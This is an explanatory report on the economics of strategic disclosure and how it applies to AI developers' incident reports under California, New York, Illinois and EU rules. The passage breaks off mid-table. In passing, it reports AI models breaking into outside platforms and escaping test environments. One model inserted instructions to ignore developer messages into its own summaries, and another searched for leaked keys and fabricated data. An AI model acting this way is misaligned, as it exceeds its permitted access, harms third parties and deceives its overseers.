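# Strategic disclosure by regulated firms and what it predicts for AI developers' reports

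## What firms know, what they must report, and the rules for AI developers

Strategic disclosure is the practice of choosing what to reveal, when and how, based on how the audience will react. It matters a lot wherever firms report to regulators. Banks see customer transactions that the police don't, so the law requires them to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a transaction may involve crime. Drug makers hear from doctors and patients when a treatment goes wrong, and must pass this on in an adverse event report. In both industries, officials learn much of what they know from the firms they supervise, and the firms know that a report can lead to an inspection, a fine or a lawsuit.

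Companies that train the most capable AI models are in the same position with the state. The developer keeps the training records, chooses the tests, and sees its models used inside the company before anyone outside can use them. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should carry out its AI law, start from the fact that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. They describe the law as a response to two risks, that legislators who act early may entrench bad rules and that waiting may leave the public exposed. California therefore trusts developers to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, gives officials some means of checking, and hopes to use what it learns to write better rules later. John Bailey takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of American state laws from the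 think tank AEI, because he sees the technology changing faster than prescriptive rules can follow. On this reasoning, a misleading report can do harm both by causing officials to miss a danger and by giving legislators a faulty record from which to draft the next law.

### Terms and tactics

Disclosure is voluntary when the firm can choose whether to report, and mandatory when the law requires it. A mandate narrows the firm's choices, but the firm must still judge whether an event fits the legal definition, on which day it "discovered" the event, and how to describe it.

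A second distinction is between verifiable information and mere assertion. Verifiable information consists of facts that a firm can withhold but cannot credibly fake once it shows the evidence. A complete log of a model's actions comes close to this. A statement that the company tested its model thoroughly and found no serious risk is mere assertion, because careful and careless developers alike can write it.

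AI developers produce two main types of report. An incident report describes a particular harmful, dangerous or unintended event. The firm must report an event only if it meets the reporting threshold, which is defined by the event's size, severity or type. A capability report describes what a model can do and how the developer tested it. It often forms part of a system card, which the developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Because a launch prompts the capability report, the developer has discretion mostly over what it measures and how it words the results.

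A firm can use, or misuse, this freedom in several ways:

- silence: it reports nothing
- narrow classification: it decides that the event falls outside the legal definition
- delay: it reports late
- over-reporting: it files many reports of little value, so that nobody can blame it for missing one
- burial: it puts the important fact deep inside a long or vague document
- not testing: it avoids learning something that it would then have to report
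- selecting results: it runs many tests and reports the flattering ones

Every item on the list can also have an innocent explanation. A firm may report late because it was still working out what had happened, or omit a test because it ran short of time or staff. Outsiders can often establish what a firm did, but they seldom have evidence of why.

### Incident reports under American state law

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report a "breakout", in which an AI system escapes its test environment and enters other people's computers. Members of Congress had proposed several bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, but none had become law. American AI developers' reporting duties come from the laws of three states.

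California acted first with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Legislators said they made reporting mandatory because the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the state's RAISE Act, repeats this finding almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027, so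 only California's is currently in force.

The three acts share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to. One with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, is a "large" frontier developer and has further duties. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, a term that covers four kinds of event:

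- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

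A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The first three kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta judged that no breakout had yet clearly met the definition.

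The states differ more on deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days to report after "discovering" the incident. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also gives 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test. The wording matters because a developer can put off a formal determination more easily than it can deny having seen the facts. In all three states, a developer must report an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury within 24 hours to the appropriate police or public safety authority.

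The report can be very brief. California and New York designed their reporting channels to collect four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Illinois requires developers to provide the first three and includes the fourth on its reporting form. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report, but none of the three acts requires it to. The public can report incidents through the same channels.

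These reports are not public. Each state exempts them from its freedom-of-information law, though officials may pass them to other parts of government. The states will each produce a yearly summary with anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

Only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to report. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Amendments had lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis of the bill prepared for the California Legislature. New York and Illinois set $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

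### Incident reports in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does. Independent experts drafted the code, and companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act.

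The code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of incident and run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, adds five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline for a death is ten days. According to ALLAI, signatories must report an infrastructure disruption once they reasonably suspect that the model caused it, without waiting for proof. Signatories must also keep their reports up to date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, whereas updates are optional in the American states.

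Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the code leaves open, which gives companies some leeway. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding. The Commission has also tried to make it less risky for companies to be candid. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this principle to the EU's treatment of data breaches but doubts whether it will hold in practice.

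The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to enforce them for new models since August 2026 and will have it for existing models from August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). After OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI reported the event to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

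The table sets the four regimes side by side as they stood in December 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55, and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 (new models) or August 2027 (existing models) |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
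| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
| Content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, whether internal use | Same as California | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement | Relevant information and possible corrective measures, with updates |
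| Publicity | Confidential; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Confidential; yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Confidential; yearly anonymised summary from 2029 | Not public |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

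### Reports on what models can do

Capability reports have different rules. In the three states, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than basic details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing these items satisfies the requirement.

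None of the acts lists the tests a developer has to run. Each large developer must write and publish its own safety framework and faces a penalty for departing from it, so the company largely sets the standard by which the state will judge it. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, provided it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full text for five years. The legislators' one direct remedy against unsupported claims was a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

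Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks on AI developers. It is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and large developers must commission one every year from 2028.

Separate rules cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers can set the alternative schedule themselves in California, but officials must agree to it in New York and Illinois. These summaries are confidential too, though an earlier version of California's bill would have made the assessments public.

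In Europe, the main reader of a capability report is the regulator. Before a company that signed the code puts a model on the market, it gives the AI Office a model report containing its analysis of systemic risks and its safeguards. The company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to reduce risk.

### OpenAI's voluntary procedure

Many odd or worrying model behaviours would not trigger any of these rules. In one case, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI later said that neither it nor the field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developer or users did not intend. In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, The Next Web objected that the company had signed a standard, the EU code, but conceded that the wiki episode did not fit cleanly into any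 of the code's categories.

OpenAI published the promised procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams review. The company then puts the case on one of three tracks, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It aims to publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days and one that needs a "minor investigation" within twelve. Cases that need a "larger investigation", generally complex ones that involve third parties, take longer, and the article gives no target for them. OpenAI may issue an early notice during an investigation and may withhold details for security or legal reasons. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership.

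OpenAI published six cases along with the procedure. In one, an unreleased model had inserted instructions to ignore developer messages into its own working summaries, and the company found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched public code repositories for leaked access keys, then fabricated earnings data when it could not get the real figures. OpenAI said it had observed all six in the previous six months, but the earliest incident dates from October 2025, about eleven months before publication. Both can be true if the company noticed the earliest incident late. The targets apply only to cases someone has already flagged, so they don't limit how long a problem can go unnoticed.

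Compared with the state laws, the procedure covers far milder events and informs the public directly. OpenAI chooses the track, and no one can fine the company for missing a target.

### California's proposed next steps

California may soon go well beyond requiring disclosure. On 18 November 2026 the governor's office released recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which do not change developers' current obligations under SB 53. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to each company, and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without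 human input. The recommendations also call for wider incident reporting, after what the governor's office counted as dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

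## When silence reveals bad news and when it does not

A buyer who asks for a used car's service record and gets no answer will probably assume that the record is bad. In the early 1980s, economists showed that under ideal conditions every firm but the worst discloses what it knows, because its audience reads silence as bad news and the firm knows this. Economists call this result unravelling.

If those conditions held in practice, officials would have little need for reporting laws. According to *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), Stephen Ross argued in 1979 that firms' own incentives to disclose make mandatory disclosure unnecessary and even undesirable. But the legislators who wrote California's AI law found that some major developers reported too little or too inconsistently, which the theory helps to explain.

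### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives a simple version of the argument. A seller offers closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may print the exact number on the label, something vaguer, or nothing, but may not lie. A customer who sees a blank label can conclude that the box is empty, because if it held three apples, the seller could have truthfully written "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, the customer can take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

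Suppose each firm's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. For a firm that answers to a safety regulator, quality might mean how safe its product is. Each firm knows its number and can either prove it or stay silent. If a firm proves its number, the audience rates it at that number. If it stays silent, the audience rates it at the average quality of the firms the audience expects to stay silent. Every firm wants the highest rating it can get.

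1. Suppose at first that every firm stays silent. The audience rates them all at 50, so any firm above 50 would do better by disclosing.
2. Once those firms disclose, silence can only come from firms between 0 and 50, and the audience lowers its rating of silence to 25. Firms between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing too.
3. The rating of silence falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on. After seven rounds only firms below 0.8 are still silent.

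The process cannot stop above zero. Suppose all firms below some cut-off t stay silent, so the audience rates a silent firm at t/2. A firm at the cut-off can get t by disclosing, which is more than t/2 for any t greater than zero, so it discloses and the cut-off falls. The result does not require quality to be evenly spread. Smith proves it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, for any continuous distribution with a lowest value, because the average of the values below a cut-off is always lower than the cut-off.

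The rounds are steps in reasoning and don't have to take place. Grossman stressed that customers don't need past experience with the seller. They only have to ask which kind of seller would gain from saying nothing.

Grossman was mainly interested in monopolies. It is fairly obvious why sellers disclose in a competitive market, since a good seller who gets lumped in with bad ones can disclose and charge more. A monopolist has no rivals to stand out from, but it still has to disclose because customers are suspicious of silence. So although there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, the lack of competitors would not by itself remove the pressure to disclose.

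In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) used a different proof to reach the same conclusion about what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party tries to influence a decision-maker by choosing which data to show. One of his examples was a regulated firm facing a regulator. A firm can always disclose everything, so no firm will accept a rating below its true quality. But a rational audience must be right on average, so it can overrate some firms only if it underrates others. Since it underrates none, it must rate every firm at its true quality. Milgrom described the audience's attitude as one of "extreme skepticism".

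Milgrom also required the buyer to act on any relevant information that arrives. Without this requirement, the buyer could decide in advance to ignore whatever the salesman says. The salesman would then have no reason to say anything useful, and neither side could do better by changing course alone. A regulator that files away reports without reading them would not meet the requirement, and firms would have little reason to tell it anything.

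### What the argument takes for granted

*Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) lists three of the conditions under which silence reveals bad news: everyone knows that the firm has the information, disclosing it costs nothing, and the audience can verify it. The audience must also be sceptical enough to draw the right conclusion from silence, the firm must care about its rating, and everyone must agree on what counts as good news.

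Grossman's example of a verifiable claim was the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is too vague to check. Where sellers can't prove quality directly, he suggested that a warranty could partly substitute for proof. A carmaker may be unable to show how well it built a car, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and customers would be right to distrust a maker that offered less than full cover. The warranty works only if both sides can see that the car has broken down.

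Proving that a report is complete is harder than proving any single fact in it. Milgrom acknowledged that in his basic model the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." An AI developer can hand over a log showing that its model broke into another company's server, but it has no comparable document to show that nothing else happened.

### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops early if disclosure has a cost. The cost could be the expense of producing and certifying the information, or the harm from rivals reading it. Smith's lecture notes give a simple version of the model in which every firm that discloses pays the same cost, c.

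In the example with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, a firm with quality x now gets x − c if it discloses. Suppose again that firms below a cut-off t stay silent and that the audience rates them at their average, t/2. The firm at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two choices:

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

A cost of 10 therefore silences every firm with quality below 20, and the audience rates the silent firms at 10. A firm with quality 15 stays silent because it would have 5 left after paying to disclose, while a firm with quality 25 discloses because it would have 15 left. Each extra point of cost silences firms across two more points of quality, and once the cost reaches 50, no firm discloses.

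The cost of disclosure keeps firms silent across a range of quality twice as wide as the cost itself, because the audience adjusts its view of silent firms. When a firm just above the old cut-off stays silent, the average quality of the silent group rises, so the audience judges silent firms a little less harshly. This gives the next firm up more reason to stay silent too.

The audience is right on average, since the silent firms do average 10. This may be enough for an investor who holds shares in many companies. But a safety regulator needs to know which firm has the problem, and in this example it can't tell a firm at 1 from a firm at 19.

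Firms in this model would be better off on average if they could all commit to silence in advance. The average rating would then be 50. When disclosure has a cost of 10, four-fifths of firms disclose, so the average firm ends up with 42 after the cost. Smith points out that this loss to firms is not necessarily a loss to society, because other companies may benefit from what a firm reveals.

Critics often object that the cost of disclosure shouldn't be treated as the same for every firm. The objection is strong for incident reports, because a firm that admits to a serious accident has more to fear from plaintiffs and the press than one that admits to a minor fault.

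### When the firm may not know

Ronald Dye (1985) and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988) explained why a firm might stay silent even when disclosure costs nothing. In their models, the firm has the information only some of the time, and the audience can't tell when. Guttman and colleagues, building on the same idea, assume that a firm with no information cannot credibly show that it has none. A firm can easily produce a test result, but proving that it doesn't have one is very hard.

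Put quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p be the probability that the firm knows its own quality. An uninformed firm must stay silent. An informed firm discloses if its quality is above a cut-off t and hides it otherwise. Silence can therefore come from two groups:

- uninformed firms, which make up a share 1 − p of all firms and have an average quality of 1/2
- informed firms that are hiding bad news, which make up a share p·t and have an average quality of t/2

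The audience rates silence at the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

[(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p·t]

At the cut-off the firm is indifferent, so this rating must equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

The positive solution simplifies to t = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)). The cut-off is about 0.41 if firms are informed half the time, and about 0.24 if they are informed nine times out of ten. It reaches zero, and unravelling is complete, only when the audience is certain that the firm is informed.

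Uninformed firms make it easier for informed firms to hide bad news. They are silent because they have nothing to disclose, and their quality is average, so they raise the rating of every silent firm. When p is 0.5, an informed firm with a quality of 0.05 gets a rating of 0.41 by staying silent. The audience knows that some silent firms are hiding bad news, but it can't lower their rating further without unfairly lowering the rating of the uninformed firms too.

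The table shows what the formula gives for several values of p.

| Probability that the firm knows (p) | Cut-off, on a 0 to 1 scale | Share of all firms that disclose | Share of all firms that know and hide | Share of silent firms that are hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 68% | 22% | 68% |
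| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% | 9% | 90% |

Even a little doubt about whether a firm is informed protects many firms. When the probability p that a firm is informed is 99%, informed firms in the worst 9% of the range can still hide their news by staying silent. As p increases, the amount of hiding rises until p reaches 0.75, because firms that used to be ignorant now have bad news to hide, and then falls. Disclosure increases all the way down the table, and outsiders can treat silence as a bad sign with more confidence.

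A good reputation has little effect on how often a firm discloses its results. Smith shows that if quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of disclosure does not depend on average quality. A firm that is expected to be good faces a higher standard for what counts as good news, so it hides results as often as a firm with a poor reputation.

Firms can also conceal bad news when others are silent for reasons besides ignorance. Smith notes that the model works equally well if some firms know the facts but can't prove them, or don't care about their rating. Some firms may choose not to find out, which makes p partly their own decision.

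### Telling the two explanations apart

In both models, firms disclose good news and withhold bad news, but outsiders should draw different conclusions from silence. If everyone knows that the firm is informed, its silence means that its news was too weak to justify the cost of disclosing. If the firm may be uninformed, a silent firm could be one of the best. In the example with p = 0.5, about 35% of silent firms are uninformed and above average.

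Banerjee and colleagues modelled a company whose investors have some information of their own. They found that when investors know the manager is informed, a silent company's shares trade below the value of its expected cash flows. When investors aren't sure, the shares can trade above that value.

What outsiders find out for themselves also affects disclosure differently in the two cases. If disclosure is costly and the manager is known to be informed, better-informed investors make disclosure less likely. If investors are unsure whether the manager knows, better information of their own can make disclosure more likely, because it helps them spot a manager who is pretending not to know. The manager then gains less by keeping quiet. So to predict whether more leaks, investigations or outside research will make firms more open, one has to know why they were silent.

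A company that blacks out part of a contract before filing it with the securities regulator knows what the missing words are, so the cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for withholding them. Smith suggests that the uncertain-knowledge model fits drug companies better, because their trials produce verifiable results at times outsiders can't predict. An investor who hears nothing about a trial may reasonably think it is still running.

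Often both explanations apply, and together they raise the cut-off more than either does alone. In the uniform example, on the scale of 0 to 100, a disclosure cost of 10 gives a cut-off of 20, and a 90% chance that the firm is informed gives a cut-off of 24. With both, the cut-off is about 35.

These models are simplified, and economists have not combined them into a general theory. In *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the field, Verrecchia (2001) wrote that the literature had no central paradigm and that each model was an attempt to explain a small piece of the puzzle. The exact cut-offs above depend on the assumption that quality is evenly spread, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the numbers.

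### Whether audiences are sceptical enough

So far we have assumed that the audience reasons perfectly, but people may not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender chose to show. The researchers also asked players to state their beliefs, so that they could compare what people thought with what they did.

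Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. The game left senders little excuse of the kind Dye described. The problem was largely that many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information when they did not get repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate.

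The uniform example gives an idea of how much credulity matters. Suppose that disclosure is free and every firm is informed, but that a share a of the audience takes a silent firm to be average and rates it at 50. The rest work out the correct average, t/2. If the firm's overall rating is the mean of everyone's ratings, the firm at the cut-off is indifferent when

t = 50a + (1 − a)·t/2, which gives t = 100a ÷ (1 + a).

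If a quarter of the audience is credulous, every firm below 20 stays silent, just as with a disclosure cost of 10. If half is credulous, the cut-off rises to 33. The audience is worse off than with a disclosure cost, though, because it overrates silent firms as a group. When a quarter is credulous, it rates them at 20 although their true average is 10, which is how it rated them under the disclosure cost.

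*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It combined label information with scanner data from American supermarkets to study salad dressing before and after the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made nutrition labels compulsory for most foods. While labels were still voluntary, unravelling was only partial. Every low-fat dressing, for which a label was good news, had one, but most of the higher-fat dressings did not.

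The unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content, so shoppers could not tell a moderately fatty one from a very fatty one. Mathios reports that the fattiest dressings lost significant sales when labels became compulsory.

That drop could have happened even if shoppers had been perfectly rational. Rational shoppers can only judge a silent group by its average, so they overrate its worst product, and a mandate would hurt that product's sales. The other facts make a purely rational explanation harder to believe. Manufacturers can easily find out how much fat is in their dressings, so shoppers had no reason to think that they didn't know. Mathios also describes labelling as a credible and low-cost way to disclose. A low cost should have kept only a narrow band of products unlabelled, but most of the higher-fat dressings had no label. This would make sense if shoppers weren't suspicious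 enough of unlabelled dressings, but also if many shoppers didn't care about fat or preferred the richer dressing.

The models predict that companies will volunteer some bad news. In the example with a disclosure cost of 10, firms between 20 and 50 disclose although they are below average. But Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that the standard models could not explain how often managers issue forecasts of poor earnings. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear being sued for withholding bad news that later comes out. The basic models leave out these motives because the managers in them care only about today's share price.

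Regulators have some advantages over a shopper or a student in a laboratory, because they are specialists and can ask questions. But like the receivers in the experiment, they rarely get feedback, because when a firm successfully hides an incident, the regulator doesn't learn that its trust was misplaced. Regulators are also less able to act on suspicion than investors, who can sell shares on a hunch, because fining a company for failing to report generally requires evidence that there was something to report.

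### What to expect from AI developers

For AI incidents, the uncertain-knowledge model predicts that outsiders can learn little from silence as long as they can't tell whether the developer looked for a problem or knew about it. A developer may be silent because its models behave well, because its monitoring is poor, or because it found a problem and didn't disclose it, and these cases look the same from outside. Developers that really don't know of a problem therefore make it safer for others to pretend they don't know of one either.

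OpenAI published six cases in September 2026. If the company noticed the earliest one late, as its dates imply, it was silent for roughly five months because it did not know about the case, and then for up to six months after it found out. It may have spent the later months investigating and writing the new disclosure procedure. An outsider at the time could not have told the two periods apart, or even known that there was anything to ask about.

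The reporting laws add further innocent reasons for silence. California keeps incident reports confidential, so the public can't tell whether a developer has reported an incident to the state. State officials can see who has filed, but the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, so a developer that has filed nothing may still have had many worrying events that it didn't have to report.

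Silence about test results can be more revealing. If a developer's published safety framework commits it to a particular test before each release, and the system card for a new model leaves out the result, readers have good reason to believe that the developer either has the result or broke its commitment. This is close to Grossman's unlabeled box. The developer could still have a good reason for the omission, such as that the result would help someone build a weapon. If the developer marks and justifies a redaction, as the state laws require in documents published under them, readers at least know that information exists.

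The work of Banerjee and colleagues suggests a further prediction, if regulators and the public react to outside information much as investors do. When outsiders are unsure what a developer knew, the developer should be more forthcoming about incidents that leave traces on other people's systems, because outsiders can check whether its silence is plausible. Incidents that stay inside the company should emerge more slowly. OpenAI's report to the EU on the Hugging Face break-in supports this only weakly, because the law required the report. The six published cases can't confirm or refute the prediction either, since they include only what the company found and chose to release.

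Better monitoring would make silence more informative, but the table suggests it might not reduce concealment right away. If the chance that a developer knows about its own incidents rose from 50% to 75%, the share of developers that disclose would rise from 29% to 50%, but the share that know about incidents and hide them would also rise, from 21% to 25%. A regulator would receive many more reports and have better reason to question the developers that sent none.

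## Reports read by rivals as well as regulators

A drug maker that publishes a promising early trial pleases its investors, but it also shows competitors where to direct their research. Verrecchia's cost model represents this harm as a fixed sum that the firm loses whenever it discloses. In 1990 Alfred Wagenhofer replaced the fixed sum with a competitor who sees the disclosure and decides whether to act on it. This makes silence harder to interpret, because a firm may be hiding good news as well as bad.

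### Impressing investors without attracting a competitor

Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, restates Wagenhofer's model with three players: a firm, the financial market and an opponent. The firm and the financial market behave as in the earlier models. The opponent harms the firm, for example by entering its product market, if it believes the firm's value is above a threshold. Economists call the firm's resulting loss a proprietary cost.

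Suppose firms' values are evenly spread from 0 to 100, the opponent enters if it believes the firm is worth at least 70, and entry costs the firm 50. In one equilibrium, firms below 40 and firms between 70 and 90 stay silent. The silent firms are worth 40 on average, so the market prices them at 40 and the opponent stays out. A firm worth 85 would be left with 35 if it disclosed, so it stays silent and is priced at 40. A firm worth 95 would keep 45, so it discloses and accepts the opponent's entry. A firm worth 60 can disclose without drawing the opponent in, because its value is below 70.

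Full disclosure is always an equilibrium in Wagenhofer's model too, and equilibria in which firms hide information exist only for some thresholds and costs. Suijs found that adding even a small fixed cost of disclosure rules out full disclosure and can lead firms to disclose nothing. In some of his cases, firms pay to publish bad news so that the opponent won't act against them.

A firm doesn't always lose when rivals read its disclosures. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, showed that some firms gain by sharing information and others by hiding it, depending on how they compete and what they know. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* separates two effects of revealing a better production process. The rival is discouraged to learn that the firm is efficient, but it may also copy part of the process. People seem to disclose with rivals in mind.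 Jansen and Pollak (2015), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, found in a laboratory experiment on two competing firms that players often disclosed selectively.

### A safety warning that hints at progress

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, applies this reasoning to two AI laboratories, A and B. The model has four steps:

1. Laboratory A finishes a safety evaluation. It privately learns whether it has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its research is at an advanced stage, and what a report would cost to check and redact.
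2. If it has the evidence, it publishes a warning or stays silent. If it has none, it can only stay silent.
3. After a warning, defenders take precautions, such as patching vulnerable software.
4. Laboratory B, which has seen either a warning or silence, keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates its research.

The warning proves that the hazard exists but doesn't mention A's progress. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, though, so B can take the warning as a sign that A is advanced. The confirmed hazard makes rushing riskier for B, while A's lead would make catching up more valuable, as long as B can still do it. B accelerates if it thinks the probability that A is advanced is above some threshold u.

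A warning gives A a benefit b, which includes the value of the precautions and any outside reward. A bears a reporting cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C. If B accelerates, a less advanced A also loses K_L, and an advanced A loses K_H. Ding assumes that K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose. Two laboratories with the same evidence and reporting cost can therefore choose differently, and the advanced one is more likely to stay silent.

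Let q be the share of laboratories with dangerous findings that are advanced, and suppose q = 0.7, u = 0.5, K_L = 1, K_H = 2, C = 5 and the reward b = 2. If B never accelerated, 40% of both types would warn, so B would believe that a warning came from an advanced laboratory with probability 0.7 and would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would lose as much by warning as it could possibly gain, so none would warn. B would conclude that every warning came from a less advanced laboratory and would have no reason to accelerate.

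The equilibrium lies in between. B accelerates with a probability x that leaves it exactly indifferent, which happens here when half of all warnings come from advanced laboratories:

0.7 × (b − 2x) = 0.3 × (b − x), which gives x = b ÷ 2.75.

With a reward of 1, B accelerates after 36% of warnings. With a reward of 2, twice as many laboratories of each type warn and B accelerates after 73% of warnings, so accelerations become four times as common. B's belief stays at 0.5 in both cases. The higher reward would increase the share of warnings from advanced laboratories if B's behaviour stayed the same, but B accelerates more often, which deters just enough advanced laboratories to keep the share constant. An official who checked only that the warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of laboratories would miss the increase in accelerations.

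When b is no greater than K_L, as with a reward of 1, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because B would take any warning as proof of a lead. Ding considers this equilibrium fragile. Less advanced laboratories have more to gain from breaking the silence, so B should attribute an unexpected warning to one of them.

### Rewards, accidents and confidential channels

Ding assumes that an accident would hurt both laboratories. If A's only reward for warning is a lower risk of that accident, A will warn only when it expects the precautions to reduce the risk by more than acceleration increases it, and by enough to justify the burden of reporting. Voluntary warnings must therefore reduce accident risk on average.

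Outside rewards, which for Ding include subsidies, publicity and protection from penalties, remove this guarantee. The example continues with Ding's illustrative risk figures, in which precautions lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and acceleration raises it by 4. The last column of the table averages over all laboratories with a dangerous finding, including those that stay silent.

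| Reward b | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Chance that B accelerates after a warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13% | 36% | −0.12 |
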